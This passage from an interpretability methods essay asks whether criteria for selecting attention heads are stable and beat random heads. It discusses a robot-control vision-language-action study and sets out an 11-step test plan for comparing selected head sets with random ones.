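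These results are less informative about lists of heads. In Chen and colleagues' pairs, the overlap between components (heads and MLP blocks) was 49% to 93%, far higher than between edges. But each circuit used more than half of the model's components, so much of that overlap was automatic. On the names task, the overlap was 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes. Neither figure shows whether a top-16 list would repeat.

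### Stability and value in a robot-control model

*Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* measures the stability of selected heads and their advantage over random heads. It studies a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The researchers searched a part of the model with 144 heads.

Their main criterion uses demonstrations in which a person steers the arm. For each moment, it finds the moments in other demonstrations when a head's output was most similar, and averages the actions the person took at those moments. A head scores well if this average is close to the action the person took at the original moment. The researchers ranked the heads on five selections from 40 demonstrations of placing a marker in a mug: all 40, two random sets of 20, the first 20 and the last 20.

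The top-20 sets overlapped by 54% to 82%, and the top-40 sets by 74% to 90%. These percentages are consistent with Jaccard overlap, which would mean that two top-20 sets shared 14 to 18 heads and two top-40 sets shared 34 to 38. Random sets of these sizes would share about 3 and 11 heads. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, though some of the agreement is automatic because several of the selections contain the same demonstrations.

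The 82.5% accuracy that random heads reached by voting comes from the test of a different criterion, which selects heads whose outputs separate the target task from other tasks.

| Heads voting | Accuracy | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 86.75% | 9.1 votes |
| Random 20 | 82.5% | 6.8 votes |
| Worst 20 | 81.25% | 6.6 votes |
| All 144 | 83.5% | 45.6 votes |

Randomly chosen heads were about 4 points less accurate than the selected ones. The researchers took this small gap as a sign that most heads carry relevant information, and they dropped the criterion. This accuracy measures how well the heads recognize a task, not how well the robot performs it.

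The study therefore shows that one criterion is stable and that another has a small advantage over random heads. These results aren't enough to place either criterion in the four-way table. The researchers used the stable criterion to select 20 heads, then fine-tuned those heads and the model's MLP layers. The robot succeeded in 72.5% of 40 trials, compared with 45% when all 144 heads were trained in the same way. This suggests that training fewer heads helps, but 20 random heads might have worked equally well.

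A comparison between criteria suggests that the choice of heads may matter. Heads chosen by the stable criterion and heads chosen by a gradient-based search both led to 80% success. Heads chosen by how badly noise harmed them led to only 15%, although the paper's text calls all three methods comparable. Some sets of heads are evidently bad choices for fine-tuning, but without random sets we can't tell whether the good ones are better than average.

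### A test plan for one criterion

A test of a single criterion should measure stability and value with the same heads, intervention and data. The following steps do this.

1. Before scoring any heads, write down the claim, the intervention, K and the outcome measure. Also state the smallest advantage over random heads that would matter in practice, such as two percentage points.
2. Split the data into three parts, for scoring heads, tuning interventions and final testing. Keep all the answers to a question in the same part, and reserve at least one template for the final test. Make the test part large enough for the claim. Near 50% accuracy, a difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of 1.5 points with about 2,200 questions, far more than the 817 in TruthfulQA.
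3. Check that the code changes only the intended heads and that the outcome measure has room to move in both directions.
4. Rank the heads on the full scoring part to get the main top-K set. Then repeat the ranking on pairs of separate halves, on each template, and with new fitting seeds if the score involves training. Break ties at random.
5. Count the heads that the repeated sets share, and compare the counts with uniform and layer-matched chance levels.
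6. Draw random sets of K heads from the same pool, some uniformly and some with the main set's number of heads in each layer. Without training, 250 sets of each kind may be practical. If each set needs a training run, draw at least 20 of each kind.
7. Fit and tune the intervention separately for every set, selected or random. Give each the same data, the same list of strengths or learning rates, and the same number of attempts.
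8. Run all the sets once on the test part, including several of the repeated selections from step 4. Compute the Monte Carlo p-value for the main set against each kind of random set. The results for the repeated selections show whether the criterion works reliably or produced one lucky list.
9. If two selections differ, test equal numbers of the heads they share and the heads they don't. If both groups work equally well, the criterion is choosing among interchangeable heads. If only the shared heads work, the changing part of the list is probably filler.
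10. For a localization claim, also intervene at heads selected for another task, and test whether the behaviour survives when the selected heads are ablated.
11. Report the selected heads, the overlaps with their chance levels, the tie-breaking rule, the number and pool of random sets, and the tuning procedure. Give the result for every set, and an interval for the advantage that accounts for both the choice of random heads and the choice of test questions.

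The criterion fails as a way to choose heads if the whole interval for its advantage over uniform random sets lies below the threshold from step 1, even if its ranking is perfectly stable. If the interval contains both zero and advantages large enough to matter, the test is inconclusive and needs more data or more sets.

If a criterion beats uniformly random sets of heads but clearly has no worthwhile advantage over layer-matched random sets, it is selecting good layers, and a simple rule for choosing layers would work as well. If repeated selections overlap little but all beat random sets, the criterion is still worth using, but this result is evidence against any claim that the behaviour resides in the particular heads that one run selected.
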